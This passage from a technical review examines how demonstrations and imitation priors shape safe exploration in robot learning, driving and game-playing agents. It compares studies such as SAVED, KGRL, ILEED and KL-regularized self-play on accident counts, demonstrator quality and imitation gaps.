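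Wagenmaker and colleagues also applied DSRL to π0, a large pretrained policy that follows instructions in everyday language, such as "turn on the toaster". After 80 episodes of practice, the robot turned on the toaster in 18 of 20 attempts, up from 5 of 20. After 65 episodes on a second task, it put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 15 of 20, though this difference could be due to chance. A third set of tests used a policy trained on more than 60,000 recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. With 100 to 150 episodes of practice, DSRL clearly improved the policy's success at moving objects, closing a drawer and stacking blocks, while RLPD again learned nothing.

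Later work supports the claim about speed but also identifies practical difficulties. *Learning to Act While Waiting* reports that DSRL improved robots with delayed responses significantly faster than residual reinforcement learning, which learns a correction to add to a pretrained policy's actions. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* points out that DSRL has to train between two and ten value networks alongside the noise policy, and its settings need tuning.

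The DSRL results include successes and rewards but not accident counts. The rise from 2 successes to 9 does not show how often the arm dropped the cube or struck the bowl during the 40 episodes in between.

### A surgical robot that plans its way back

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations*, did measure violations of declared limits. Their algorithm, SAVED, simulates many possible action sequences with a learned model and rejects a sequence for either of two reasons:

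- Too many of its simulated runs break a limit that the designer has declared, such as staying clear of an obstacle.
- Any of its simulated runs ends too far from every state that was part of an earlier successful attempt.

The demonstrations provide the first successful attempts, and the robot adds its own successes to them. The robot may pass through unfamiliar states, but each plan must end in a state from which an earlier attempt succeeded.

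In four simulated navigation tasks, with 50 to 100 imperfect demonstrations each, SAVED never violated a limit. Without the rule about where plans end, it succeeded much less often, especially around obstacles. Three competing algorithms also mostly stayed within the limits during their first 100 episodes, almost matching SAVED on violations, but they never completed a task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues then tested SAVED on a da Vinci surgical robot, whose cable-driven arms are hard to control precisely. The tasks were to trace a figure of eight and tie a surgical knot in a practice model. SAVED had to complete each movement faster than the demonstrations while staying within 1 cm of them. For the knot, SAVED controlled only the arm that wraps the thread, and a fixed program controlled the other.

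SAVED successfully traced the figure in over 80% of its training attempts and tied the knot in over 75%. After about an hour of training, it tied the knot in 20 out of 20 trials, averaging about 22 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations. An attempt counted as successful only if the robot stayed within the limit throughout, so fewer than a quarter of the knot-tying attempts could have included a violation. The paper calls violations "occasional" and plots them without giving a total.

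On the knot, one of the two competing algorithms rarely left the permitted region but almost never finished, while the other left it in almost every attempt and never finished. On the figure of eight, both left the region in nearly every attempt.

A violation here meant moving more than 1 cm from the demonstrations, whether or not anything was damaged. The robot could stay within this limit without repeating the demonstrated movement. A figure of eight crosses itself in the middle, and SAVED found a shortcut through the crossing to the end point, skipping much of the demonstrated path. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore had to divide the figure into segments and train on each separately.

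### Learning what to forbid from bad examples

SAVED requires the designer to declare the limits, whereas Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained a network to infer them from examples of good and bad actions in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*. When the agent proposes an action outside the inferred limits, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest permitted one.

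Pham and colleagues recorded a person steering a dot through a simulated maze 500 times, which gave 7,228 good examples. They produced 15,994 bad examples by sampling moves that would have hit something and by reversing the person's moves. Reversed moves are poor examples of danger because a step back along a safe path is usually harmless, so the constraint network may have partly learned which way the person was heading. They acknowledge that these shortcuts work only because the maze is simple.

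With the learned limits, the agent started and ended with higher rewards. Pham and colleagues attribute the better start to fewer collisions, but they report reward curves, not collision counts. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the target and lost 10 for a collision. Ignoring the small penalties for time and distance, an agent would average 8 points whether it reached the target 90% of the time and crashed the other 10%, or reached it 80% of the time and never crashed.

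A second version of the method, CERES, collects its own examples. When it is unclear whether an action was safe, a separate recovery policy is run repeatedly from the resulting state to check whether it can survive a set number of steps. If every attempt fails, the algorithm labels the action as bad. In simulated mazes with randomly placed obstacles, CERES gave higher rewards when the constraint network could observe the obstacles but the main policy could not. The benefit was less clear when the main policy could observe everything.

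CERES learns about danger by crashing, which is harmless in simulation. On a real robot, each failed recovery could be an accident, and someone would have to return the robot to the dangerous state for another attempt.

### Exploration noise shaped by demonstrations

Even without bad examples, demonstrations also contain information about danger. People tend to repeat nearly the same movement where precision matters and to vary more where it doesn't. In *Towards safe and efficient learning in the wild*, Padalkar, Stulp and colleagues (2025) used this variation to shape a robot's random trials. Their method, KGRL, starts from the average demonstrated path and lets the agent depart further from it where the demonstrations varied more. Fixed limits on the robot's position apply throughout.

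Padalkar and colleagues tested KGRL on a real seven-joint arm that had to plug in and lock a BNC connector, a common cable connector. A person guided the arm through the task five times. Copying these movements failed because the copy did not account for contact forces or small position errors. With KGRL, the arm reached a 100% success rate within 45 episodes and used less force than at the start. The robot can detect collisions, and the reward function subtracted 50 points for one, but they give no collision count for this experiment. They also tested no other learning method on the real arm.

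Their simulation does compare accidents. A robot had to move through a narrow passage after nine demonstrations. Before training began, the researchers added an obstacle on the demonstrated path and declared part of the area off limits. They compared KGRL with residual reinforcement learning, which added equally large random corrections everywhere:

| Method | Wall collisions | Entries into the forbidden zone | Learning |
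|---|---|---|---|
| Residual learning | Many | Many | Slow, often stuck in the passage |
| Residual learning with hand-set safety filters | None | None | Slow, often stuck in the passage |
| KGRL | Effectively none | None | Reached the goal from the start |

The safety filters prevented accidents but did not speed up learning. KGRL stayed out of the forbidden zone because it had a rule against entering. It had no rule about the walls, but avoided them because all nine demonstrators' paths had passed through the gap in nearly the same place. This is direct evidence that demonstrations can protect a robot from a hazard its rules don't cover.

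The obstacle was the only hazard directly on the average demonstrated path. No fixed limit covered it, so the robot could learn to avoid it only through a penalty for coming too close. The study reports that this penalty fell during training, but its accident counts cover only the walls and the forbidden zone, not the obstacle.

### Smooth motion as a separate result

KGRL's movements were jerky even though they stayed within the demonstrated range. At each step, KGRL planned a new path near the demonstrations, changed it at random, and executed only the first point, so the robot jumped between paths that were each plausible.

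In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Padalkar (2026) fixed this by making each new path continue from the robot's recent positions. The smoother version learned the connector task about as fast as the original, reaching 100% success after 44 episodes instead of 42. During the first ten episodes, its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was orders of magnitude lower.

Smoothness may also reduce wear and the risk of damage. However, the smoother robot reacted more slowly to high contact forces, and training reduced those forces less than it did for the original. In simulation, the smoother robot also took longer to learn to avoid the obstacle.

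Low jerk is only a rough sign of natural motion. A slow mechanical sweep can have very little jerk and still look nothing like a person's movement. Padalkar measured the motion but did not test whether observers found it natural or could predict it.

### Situations the demonstrations did not cover

A robot that stays close to demonstrations is most at risk when something has changed since people recorded them. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) tests this on a real robot that had to lift an object after experimenters put an obstacle in its way that was absent during training. The unmodified policy hit the obstacle, but when an optimiser chose the policy's noise, the robot went around it and completed the lift.

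The frozen policy could therefore produce a safe path, but did not do so without the optimiser. The demonstrations contained no obstacle to avoid, so imitating them did not make the detour likely, and the optimiser had to select it.

The experiments differ in what they measured and in how far they took the robot from its recordings:

| Study | Measure of accidents | Largest change from the demonstrations |
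|---|---|---|
| PARROT (Singh and colleagues) | None | New objects, and tasks needing an unrecorded skill |
| SFP (Bagatella and colleagues) | None | New tasks and false sensor readings |
| DSRL (Wagenmaker and colleagues) | None | New scenes for policies trained on large datasets |
| SAVED (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | Violations of declared limits | Faster movement between the same start and goal |
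| Learned constraints (Pham and colleagues) | Only as part of the reward | Randomly placed obstacles |
| KGRL (Padalkar and colleagues) | Wall collisions and forbidden-zone entries, in simulation | A new obstacle and a new forbidden zone |

None of the six studies counted accidents on a real robot in a situation far from the demonstrations. The studies that moved furthest from the demonstrations, by changing the task or corrupting the robot's sensors, did not measure accidents. SAVED has the most detailed accident results on a real robot, but it assumes a nearly fixed start and a known goal. The obstacle test in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* comes closest, but it changed only one thing, and the robot was no longer learning.

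### What a short list of hazards can show

Every accident count in these experiments covers a few hazards that the researchers chose in advance. This allows researchers to compare methods fairly, because each method faces the same walls and everyone agrees on what counts as a collision. The counts can also show that a method is unsafe, since a method that keeps hitting known walls is unlikely to do better with unknown ones.

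Experiments with no failures do not rule out a low failure rate. SAVED's navigation tests included three tasks with obstacles, each with three runs of 100 training episodes. If those 900 episodes were independent and none had a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in 300, at 95% confidence. Episodes within a run are not independent, because the robot learns from one to the next, so the real uncertainty is larger. Likewise, the 20 successful knots are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%.

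More episodes would narrow these ranges, but only for the kinds of accident the experimenters count. If they count only collisions with walls, a robot that pushes a cup off the table adds nothing to the accident total, however long the test runs.

A short list can also lead readers to credit demonstrations with what the rules achieved. Padalkar describes an earlier method in which experts wrote the safety limits and task knowledge by hand. A real robot using it learned to pour liquid in 16 minutes with no unsafe interactions and no imitation prior. An experiment can show what demonstrations add only if it includes hazards that the agent has no rule against, as KGRL's simulation did with the walls. Putting some of those hazards where no demonstrator went, and counting collisions from the first episode, would be even more informative.

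## Experiments on expert, mixed and better-informed demonstrators

A limit learned from demonstrations permits whatever the demonstrators did, so what the agent may try depends on who they were. A single expert has few bad habits but also makes few mistakes, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from one. Recordings of many people cover more situations, but they also allow the agent to copy careless or harmful acts. Demonstrators may also know something the agent can't observe, in which case imitating them closely can be reckless.

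### One driver in twenty

An agent can make the habit of a small minority of demonstrators its normal behaviour without breaking the limits meant to keep it close to the demonstrations. Suppose 95% of recorded drivers never take a shortcut across a pedestrian square and 5% always take it. A prior fitted to the pooled recordings gives the shortcut a probability of 5%, and a reward for short journeys favours it. A support limit allows the agent to take it every time. Under a KL budget, taking it every time uses only 3.0 nats, the logarithm of 20. With a KL penalty of λ = 1 and a reward that overrates the shortcut by 5, the agent takes it 89% of the time. Even a quantilizer with q = 0.05, which keeps a one-in-a-million event very rare, can take the shortcut on every trip.

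It also matters how the 5% is spread among people. Suppose a trip passes ten such squares, and 5% of drivers are consistently careless and take every shortcut, while the rest take none. If the prior conditions on what the driver has done so far, then once the agent has taken one shortcut, the prior predicts the other nine, and all ten together use only 3.0 nats. If instead every driver took each shortcut 5% of the time, independently, the average would be the same but all ten would use 30 nats.

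### One expert or six operators

The best-known controlled comparison of demonstrators comes from Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by remote control. Six other operators, two of them experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, recorded 50 each. In the simulated Square task, a robot arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table gives success rates for plain behaviour cloning and for a version with a recurrent network, which remembers recent observations:

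| Recordings | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 300 from all six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| 100 from the two best of the six | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| The same 100, plus 100 from the two worst | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 100 from the two worst | 22.0% | 39.3% |

Adding the worst operators' recordings improved the policy with memory but worsened the one without it. Perhaps recent movements show which operator's style the policy is following, so it doesn't have to blend different styles. If so, the same memory that makes mixed data useful also makes a consistently careless driver easy to imitate.

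Recordings from weaker operators may also show how to recover from mistakes that experts rarely make. Suppose an expert misses a grasp in one run out of 200 and a novice in one out of five. Then 200 recordings would contain about one second attempt if the expert made them and about 40 if the novice did. The recordings in this dataset all end in success, so any missed grasp is followed by a recovery. The study doesn't show that recoveries caused the improvement, though, because the larger set also had twice as many recordings.

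In *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) describe two ways an agent can go wrong when it has only safe demonstrations. It may avoid everything undemonstrated, or it may enter unfamiliar states because they seem to offer high rewards. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, penalises states that a classifier judges to be unlike the demonstrated ones, so the agent benefits from returning to demonstrated states. The demonstrations don't show how to return, so the agent has to learn this by trial.

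Mandlekar and colleagues also recorded deliberate failures. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator put a can into a bin once and threw it outside the bin once. Plain cloning succeeded 64% of the time and cloning with memory 70%. These figures overstate the policies' performance, because each is the best of 40 tests during training, averaged over three runs. If a policy succeeded in exactly half its attempts, the best of 40 independent tests of 50 attempts each would average about 65%. Both results are therefore close to what faithful imitation would produce, since the operator failed on purpose half the time.

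BCQ, which chooses among a few imitated actions by estimated value, had a success rate of only 44.7%, although it might have been expected to do better because it also learns from the reward for success. On recordings of partly trained simulated agents lifting a cube, BCQ had succeeded 91.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for cloning with memory. On the six operators' Square recordings, BCQ's rate was 14.0% and that of cloning with memory was 78.0%. A method that separates good from bad behaviour in machine recordings may therefore fail to do so in human ones.

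### Estimating who is skilled

A designer can avoid treating every demonstrator as equally good by estimating their skill. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use only the identity of the person behind each recording. Their method, ILEED, assumes that demonstrator i follows a mixture of one shared good policy π* and uniform choice among the |A| available actions:

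$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i}{|A|}$$

The algorithm fits the good policy and each demonstrator's skill ρ_i together by maximum likelihood, and in a variant, skill depends on the situation. Across seven combinations of the Square operators, ILEED averaged 66.4%, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. With all six operators' recordings, the two methods tied at 78.0%.

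ILEED can also combine skills from different demonstrators. In one simulation, each of three demonstrators was an expert at one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.70, while the best demonstrator earned 0.44. When the demonstrators acted well half the time outside their speciality, the best of them did slightly better than ILEED.

The model treats weakness as random noise, so it cannot represent a consistent bad habit. This does no harm in the shortcut example, where the best fit is a good policy that never takes the shortcut, and the 5% of drivers who do take it are classed as acting at random. But suppose 95% of drivers roll through a stop sign and 5% stop. Without other evidence of skill, the model treats the majority's behaviour as good, so the best fit makes rolling through the good policy and classes the careful drivers as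 random.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, replace the assumption of random weakness with the assumption that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. An action that is common among strong demonstrators and rare among weak ones is probably optimal, so they use the classifier's predictions to score every action. The algorithm alternates between updating these scores and updating its estimate of each demonstrator's skill.

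The recordings alone can't show which of the two policies is good. Swapping the good and bad policies and changing a skill of 0.9 to 0.1 fits the data equally well. An expert therefore has to label at least one action. Pan and colleagues used five labels in their main tests and found that one worked about as well. In the shortcut example, somebody has to say which of the two kinds of driver that the data can reveal is acceptable.

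In four simulated movement tasks, the method scored far higher than others that learned from the same mixed data. In the task with a four-legged robot, it scored about 6,080, compared with 1,740 for the next best of these methods and 5,660 for a standard algorithm that received only the optimal recordings. When only about 10% of the data were optimal, it still beat the other mixed-data methods, but it scored lower than the standard algorithm on three tasks. The tests matched the method's assumptions closely, because the data came from exactly two simulated policies and the researchers set one parameter to the true share of optimal data.

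In that harder test, between 21% and 57% of the actions that the algorithm first labelled optimal were not optimal. Practice in the environment corrected most of these errors, raising the share of correct labels to between 88% and 99.9%. This correction comes late for a robot that could do damage, because the agent begins its practice by pursuing the faulty scores. *REALM* (2026) takes the older idea of estimating skill from identity and applies it to the people who label data for language models.

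### Filtering the recordings

Another approach is to delete weak recordings before fitting the prior. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks recordings by the spectral power of the robot's movement, on the theory that clumsy control affects the frequencies, and reports consistent improvements. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, proved that this score equals the recording's length squared times the average squared distance of the robot's hand from the origin. Shuffling the positions would leave the score unchanged, so it can't measure smoothness. On the Square recordings it ranked demonstrations almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.999.

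The length of a recording is still a useful guide to the operator's skill. Xu and colleagues trained diffusion policies on the six operators' 300 Square recordings. Policies trained on the shortest half succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for a random half. But training on all 300 gave 79.7%, and no filtered set significantly beat the full data on any of their main tests. The best filtered set, with three quarters of the recordings, reached 82.4%, so a modest gain remains possible. A quarter of the recordings chosen for diversity gave only 41.7%, compared with 62.5% for a random quarter. The diverse quarter included 51 recordings by the least skilled operators and only two by the most skilled.

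Results also depended on the test procedure. Under the original one, keeping the shortest three quarters of the recordings appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7%. After the researchers changed which version of each policy they scored, the number of test runs and the random starting conditions, success was 80.5% with the full data and 79.5% with the filtered set. This is a reason for caution about larger claims, such as the gains of up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots that *Quality over Quantity* (2026) reports over other filters. That method scores recordings by their influence on the trained policy instead of their apparent quality. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) supports the reasoning behind this, reporting that recordings of higher apparent quality do not always produce a better policy.

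*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) corrupted 40% of the demonstrations of a simple simulated task, carrying an object to a goal. In one version, the corrupted runs were shaky or stopped early. Success fell from 72.0% to 55.3%, and the best demonstration filter restored it to 71.3%. The other version, the most informative of these tests for safety, used a specific wrong action in which the gripper opened halfway and dropped the object. Success fell from 62.7% to 36.0%, and the best of seven filters raised it only to 48.0%. A filter that preferred smooth motion rated the runs with a dropped object above the clean ones.

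The estimates come from three runs of 50 attempts, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Bedi's explanation is that imitation averages out random wobble but not a wrong action that always occurs in the same place. The shortcut is an error of this second kind, and a driver can take it very smoothly. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) weights parts of each recording separately instead of scoring it as a whole. Where an operator tried again, it gives less weight to the mistake just before. This could keep the recovery and discount the error, but only if the operator noticed the error and retried.

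Filtering also only modestly changes what a KL limit allows. If a filter removes nine out of ten shortcut drivers, their share falls from 5% to about 0.5%, and the KL divergence of a policy that always takes the shortcut rises from 3.0 to 5.3 nats. An agent limited to 10 nats can still take it every time. The filtering studies don't reveal this weakness because they measure task success.

### Imitators that outplay their demonstrators

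An imitator trained on mixed demonstrators can also outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks similar to language models to predict the next move in records of online chess games. The networks were not given the board position or the moves a strong player would prefer. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their data. The third did not surpass the players in its data.

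The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the network plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imitator can't beat the best of its demonstrators if all of them face the same situations equally often, because its expected reward is the average of theirs. At a temperature near zero, the network always plays the move it predicts people are most likely to play, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators. If weak players blunder in different ways but often find the same good move, the vote removes the blunders. In the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess program's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%.

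Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network did not improve because stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves fewer individual errors for a vote to cancel. They add that the effect is not evidence of new ideas beyond the reach of a human expert. Each move is a popular human choice, although a player rated 1000 would be unlikely to play a whole game without the usual blunders.

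Lowering the temperature of an imitation prior would also tighten a limit on exploration. The designer usually does this by raising each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the shortcut's probability falls from 5% to 0.28%, and the divergence from the prior of a policy that always takes it rises from 3.0 to 5.9 nats. Like a vote, this method removes errors that people make separately but reinforces those that most of them share. A bad habit shared by 60% of drivers rises to 69% at the same temperature and approaches certainty as the temperature nears zero.

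### Why a few good demonstrations are not enough for safety

Abbeel and Ng say in a footnote that their guarantee of final performance holds even if only a few of many demonstrations are good. Their agent learns a model of the dynamics from the recordings. The model has to be accurate for only one good policy, which the agent can find by comparing predicted rewards. Extra recordings of bad flying do no harm and may even show the agent which movements lead to a crash.

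To be safe, an agent must avoid every harmful option, even though one good option is enough for it to perform well. Suppose 1% of the demonstrators are good, and several other groups, each also 1% of the total, have their own dangerous habits. To always follow the good group, the agent needs a KL budget of at least 4.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 100), which is also enough for it to always follow any one of the dangerous groups. The reward, which may be faulty, determines which group it follows.

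An agent can learn from experience to distrust a bad demonstrator. In *Bayesian Q-learning With Imperfect Expert Demonstrations*, Che, Zhu and colleagues (2022) give the expert's actions a bonus that shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of its own estimates. They tested this on a chain of 50 steps with an expert who always walked to the far end, where there was either a treasure or a bomb. The agent quickly found the treasure and learned to avoid the bomb. But it could learn about the bomb only from the penalty for reaching it, so in a real setting the harm would have to occur at least once before the agent learned to avoid it.

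### Demonstrators who know more than the agent

Even flawless demonstrators can mislead an agent that observes less than they do. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fruit picker who squeezes each piece to check that it is ripe. A robot without a sense of touch should turn the fruit and look at it from all sides, but nobody does that in the demonstrations. The paper uses the term "imitation gap" for this difference between what the demonstrator and the agent can observe.

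The main example is a version of the Tiger-Treasure problem, a classic puzzle with two doors. Opening the door with gold behind it earns 10 points, and opening the door with a tiger behind it loses 100. Anyone can listen at the doors first, which loses 1 point and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so it goes straight to the gold without listening. In the recordings, it opens each door half the time. An agent that copies this behaviour without knowing where the tiger is opens a door at random. Ignoring discounting, it scores −45 points on average, while an agent that listened first would score 9.

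A strict limit forces the agent into this failure. Listening never occurs in the recordings, so a support limit forbids it, as does a KL budget of any size measured from agent to demonstrator. Opening a door at random has a divergence of zero. A support limit prevents any event the demonstrators never cause only if the agent and the demonstrators see the same state, which they don't here. The quantilizer's guarantee fails for the same reason. The expert never meets the tiger, so the bound on expected harm is zero, but the agent meets the tiger half the time.

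A softer limit helps only if the reward is strong enough to overcome it. A KL penalty depends on how rare an action is under the prior, so it discourages a useful precaution as much as an equally rare harmful action. If a learned prior gives listening a probability of 0.001, a policy that always listens has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the prior. With a penalty of λ = 10, and ignoring any later penalties, an agent that knows the rewards listens only about 18% of the time and otherwise opens a door blindly.

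An agent also won't necessarily ask for help. The cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda asks only when its plausible models of the demonstrator make different predictions. Here, those models would all come to predict that the expert picks each door half the time, so the imitator would stop asking and start guessing. Its prediction would be accurate but wouldn't help it find the gold.

Vuorio and colleagues' remedy, called BIG, has the agent learn what the expert wants instead of what the expert does:

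1. Infer from the demonstrations which outcomes the expert values.
2. Have the designer list the states where the agent may gather information, and set a reward for visiting them as a fraction k of the highest possible reward.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected reward, given the agent's uncertainty about its situation.

In the Tiger-Treasure problem with imperfect hearing, the agent guessed too soon at low values of k. Higher values made it listen longer and find the gold more often, but at k = 1 it listened forever without opening a door. BIG also worked for a middle range of k in a larger maze that the agent saw as images. In these tests, the agent had an exact method for updating its beliefs, which a real robot would not have.

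Vuorio and colleagues point out that the problem can't be solved without outside information about the risks of exploring, because the expert's data don't show which states are safe to explore. The designer has to supply that information, even though one of the main reasons for using demonstrations was to avoid specifying what is safe.

It may be easier to record people who share the agent's ignorance, for example by letting them see only what the robot's cameras show. If even 5% of the demonstrators had to listen at the doors, always listening would use 3.0 nats instead of an infinite number. The designer would then have to filter the recordings carefully. Listening takes extra time, so a filter that keeps the shortest recordings would delete those demonstrators' recordings first, and a majority vote would override their choices.

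## Driving and game experiments on human-like conduct

Unlike most robotics researchers, those who work on driving and games measure whether their agents behave like people, because the agents have to interact with people on the road or in a game. They often train agents by self-play, in which every simulated driver or player follows a copy of the same policy. Self-play has produced superhuman chess and Go programs without any recordings of human games. In tasks that require cooperation, however, the copies may develop conventions that work only with each other.

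### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated drivers in two stages. They first fitted an imitation prior by maximum likelihood to recordings of expert humans driving Waymo's cars. Each recording lasts nine seconds, so 200 of them make up 30 minutes. They then kept the prior fixed and trained a policy from scratch by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

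The reward was sparse. A driver gained 1 point for coming within two metres of its destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and otherwise received nothing. Driving on the wrong side of the road costs nothing under this reward. To discourage such habits, the algorithm minimised

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\beta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\bigr)\bigr]$$

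The first term comes from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. The second is a KL penalty with λ = 0.075, averaged over the states the agent visits. The KL divergence takes the human prior β as its first argument, which is the more lenient order because it still permits some behaviour that was never demonstrated.

On its own, the 30-minute prior reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes. The agent trained with it did so in 97%, so the reward corrected most of the prior's mistakes. The penalty was meant to make the trained agent drive more like a human, not to make its early trials safe. Self-play began with almost random driving, and the agent learned to avoid crashes by crashing in simulation.

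### Fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the agents in 10,000 new scenes. In each scene, one agent drove a car, and all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other road user was in front of it and the agent was moving towards them. The table also includes SMART, an imitation model that other researchers had trained on the full Waymo dataset.

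| Driver | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached goal with neither | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no penalty | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.725 |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% | About the same |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% | 0.755 |

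With 30 minutes of recorded human driving, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the agent left the road more than twice as often, so the share of scenes completed without either problem hardly changed. Ten minutes was too little. At-fault collisions still fell, to 1.4%, but total collisions rose to 3.9%.

The remaining collisions were also milder, as measured by how much the agent's velocity changed on impact. The share of at-fault collisions with a change above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. That is about 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions without the penalty and one of the 62 with it. These counts are approximate because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The shares above 5 and 15 mph imply an average change of at least 2.4 metres per second without the penalty, but the reported average is 2.1.

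This measure is also a poor guide to injuries outside the car. By the same formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph changes speed by only about 1.6 mph, so the crash would count as minor.

Much of the improvement may come from driving more slowly. The penalty increased the average trip time from 3.8 to 6.4 seconds, which is closer to human speed. The algorithm discounts rewards by 1% for each tenth of a second of delay, so arriving 2.6 seconds later reduces the reward's value by about 23%, which gives an agent without the penalty a strong reason to hurry. The penalty reduced the agent's error relative to the recorded driver from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the direction of travel and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. In videos, agents trained with the penalty also kept longer distances and gave way at junctions. The study doesn't include an agent with a simple penalty for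 speed, so it can't show how much of the safety gain requires human data.

### The driver that looked most human

SMART had the highest realism score, which measures how closely features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other objects match those in the recordings. But it caused more than twice as many collisions as the self-play agents that used 30 minutes of human data. In at least 29% of scenes, it neither hit anything nor left the road but still failed to reach its destination. A version of SMART trained on only 30 minutes of recordings was at fault for a collision in 12.5% of scenes.

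A driver can score well on realism and still crash, because the score rewards typical behaviour and crashes are rare. One collision in 60 drives hardly changes the overall distribution of speeds and distances. SMART also learned mainly by matching recordings, whereas the self-play agents lost a point for every collision and had billions of steps to learn to avoid them.

### What replayed traffic leaves out

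Replayed road users can't react, so they will drive into a car that has stopped unexpectedly, and they never take advantage of a cautious driver or misunderstand a hesitant one. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents against replayed traffic. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with such traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% when every car followed the same learned policy. A low collision rate with replayed traffic can therefore partly reflect an agent's having trained on it.

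The advantage over imitation in avoiding collisions nearly disappeared in the 200 test scenes where the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often. Agents trained with at least 30 minutes of human data caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of runs, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for self-play without the penalty. SMART still finished far fewer scenes successfully. When the other cars instead followed a simple rule that let them brake for the agent, collision rates were 2.2–3.6% with the penalty and 3.8% without it. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that their nine-second scenes contain too few difficult encounters for the agent to practise on.

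The 30-minute figure also excludes some of the data the method needs. Self-play took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from 50,000 recorded scenes, or about 125 hours of traffic. An agent with the same 30-minute prior but only ten scenes to practise in caused collisions in 14% of test scenes. Nobody ran these policies on a real car, so their behaviour among people who can react remains untested.

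Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested an earlier version of the method in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*. They also used 30 minutes of human driving, but only 200 training scenes and a much slower simulator. Without the penalty, cars collided in 8.9% of cases when driving among copies of themselves and in 27.3% among replayed human drivers, so the copies had learned to rely on one another's habits. With the penalty, the rates were 6.4% and 14.7%. The agents also stayed closer to the recorded paths in the training scenes, with an average error of 0.54 instead of 1.32. But they left the road more often in the test scenes, as in the later study, and a stronger penalty increased these errors. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest that the agent was copying some of the prior's mistakes.

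The reward in both studies leaves out most of what makes driving acceptable, such as keeping a safe distance and obeying traffic rules. Cornelisse and Vinitsky rely on the penalty to produce these behaviours, but say it is unclear whether it can do so.

### Looking ahead without leaving human play

Game researchers had already used the same idea to make programs both strong and human-like. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, started with imitation priors for chess and Go. Such priors predict human moves well but play worse than the people they imitate. The strongest chess prior in the study falls hundreds of rating points short of those players, probably because it doesn't plan ahead as people do.

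They added Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations. At each position, it next explores the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,\beta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n(a)+1}$$

Here Q(a) is the move's average result so far, β(a) is its probability under the prior, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. A large c keeps the search close to human moves. Other researchers had already proved that this rule approximately maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from the prior.

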